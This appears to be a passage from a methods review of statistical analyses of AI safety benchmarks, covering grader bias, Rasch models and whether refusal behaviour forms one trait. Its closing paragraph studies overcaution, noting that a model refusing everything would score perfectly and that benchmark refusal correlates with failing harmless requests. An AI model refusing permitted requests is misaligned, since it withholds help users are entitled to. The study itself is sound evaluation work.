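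The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may partly reflect how the benchmarks were graded, a possibility they don't discuss. They estimated each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The contextual harm factor consists of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These are also the only two benchmarks graded by string matching (searching the response for set phrases), so a model that refuses in unusual words could do badly on both.

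This could be a coincidence. The factors contain four, two and two benchmarks, so if the benchmarks were assigned at random, the two string-matched ones would form their own factor 2 times in 28, or 7% of the time. Regrading both with the grader used for HarmBench would be a better test. If AdvBench then grouped with the other harmful-request benchmarks, the grading method would be the likely explanation.

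However, adding a second grader doesn't guarantee independent verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI grader. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for the graders' shared errors.

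Randomly changing some verdicts doesn't rule out systematic bias, because random changes won't reproduce a mistake that a grader makes every time it sees a certain prompt. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) made such changes 1,000 times, and a correlation between two of its measures moved only from −0.810 to an average of −0.806, but the paper acknowledges that the verdicts could still be systematically biased.

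One way to put the grader into the null is to give each grader a severity. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the Rasch model that does this for graded scores. For passes and failures it becomes

log-odds of a pass = model's ability − item's difficulty − grader's severity.

This corrects for a grader that is strict about everything, but not for one that is strict about certain prompts or lenient toward models from its own family. If a single grader marks every response, its severity also can't be separated from the items' difficulty.

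An evaluator can look for the other biases by using a different grader for each model's responses. If the excess co-failure is smaller than when one grader marks both, the shared grader probably caused part of it. If it isn't smaller, the two graders may share a bias. Shared failures are rare, so a person can usually read all of them. That person should also read a sample of the passes to look for failures that a lenient grader missed.

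### Is there a single safety trait?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is "primarily unidimensional", meaning that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each prompt in each language. Their main evidence was a sampling-adequacy index of 0.942 and a ratio of 7.37 between the first and second eigenvalues.

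The index, called KMO after Kaiser, Meyer and Olkin, measures whether the data suit factor analysis. It is

KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σq²),

where r is the correlation between two variables, q is what remains of that correlation after allowing for all the other variables, and the sums run over all pairs. A value near 1 means that the correlations come from something several variables share, but not that all the variables share the same thing. Suppose MultiJail's 18 harm categories formed two groups of nine, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and none between them. Within a group, q would be 0.8/(1 + 7 × 0.8) = 0.12, and KMO would be 0.98. The index would be even higher than the real one, although the two groups measured completely unrelated traits.

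The eigenvalue ratio depends on noise as well as on the number of traits. In the same example, if the two traits correlate at 0.785, categories in different groups correlate at about 0.63 and the ratio is about 7.5. If there is only one trait but the scores are noisier, so that every pair of categories correlates at 0.26, the ratio is 7.3. An evaluator who finds a ratio of 7.37 therefore can't tell from it which description is right. Both examples also pass the test used by Zhang and colleagues, who required a ratio above 3.

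Zhang and colleagues also simulated the effect of noise. In simulated data with one trait, the first component accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. They got a ratio of only 3.31 on a second benchmark, XSafety, and called the evidence borderline. But they collected only one response per prompt for XSafety, so noise could explain some of the difference.

The 61 configurations are also not independent, because they are 16 base models run at up to four sampling settings each. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, including those with the highest failure rates. A large first factor could partly reflect the difference between a few Grok models and the rest.

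The analyst could interpret the ratio by comparing it with the ratios of tables generated from a one-skill null. If most of those were near 7, the real table would be consistent with a single trait, but if most were near 20, it would be evidence for a second. The analyst should also generate tables with a second trait that correlates at 0.785 with the first, to measure how often the test detects it.

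Zhang and colleagues made a partial check of this kind. They fitted a model with one main trait and correlated the residuals between prompts. The average correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, both far below a rule-of-thumb cutoff of 0.2. These correlations suggest that the harm categories don't measure very different traits, and they are better evidence for this than the eigenvalue ratio. But an average can hide a few strongly related prompts, and grouping by category can't reveal a trait that depends on how a request is phrased.

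Stewart and colleagues found a difference of that kind in HarmBench. They hid a fifth of the results from 81 models and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with one ability typically gave the hidden results a probability of 72%. Using separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests raised this to 77%. The estimated copyright ability correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorized it. The direct and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785, the value used in the example above. Separating these two still improved predictions slightly without the copyright items.

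Some of their other evidence is weaker. Their eigenvalue cutoff came from random tables that kept only the items' pass rates, so a difficulty factor could exceed it. One of their one-ability models, which allows unequal item slopes, did far worse than the others. It fitted even the training data worse than its special case, the Rasch model, so the fitting procedure evidently missed the best parameter values. The comparison between 72% and 77% doesn't rely on that fit, but it does rely on the two AI graders, whose treatment of copyright requests could also have set those items apart.

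Zhang and colleagues' results also differ by language in a way that one trait can't explain. The non-reasoning Grok configurations failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The researchers' full statistical model therefore gives each configuration a separate adjustment for each language.

Even if one trait explains which harmful requests a model refuses, that trait may not be safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on MultiJail, including on the 45 prompts that GPT-5.2 rated as benign or mostly harmless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, where models pass by answering. Models that did well on HarmBench and a similar benchmark tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.
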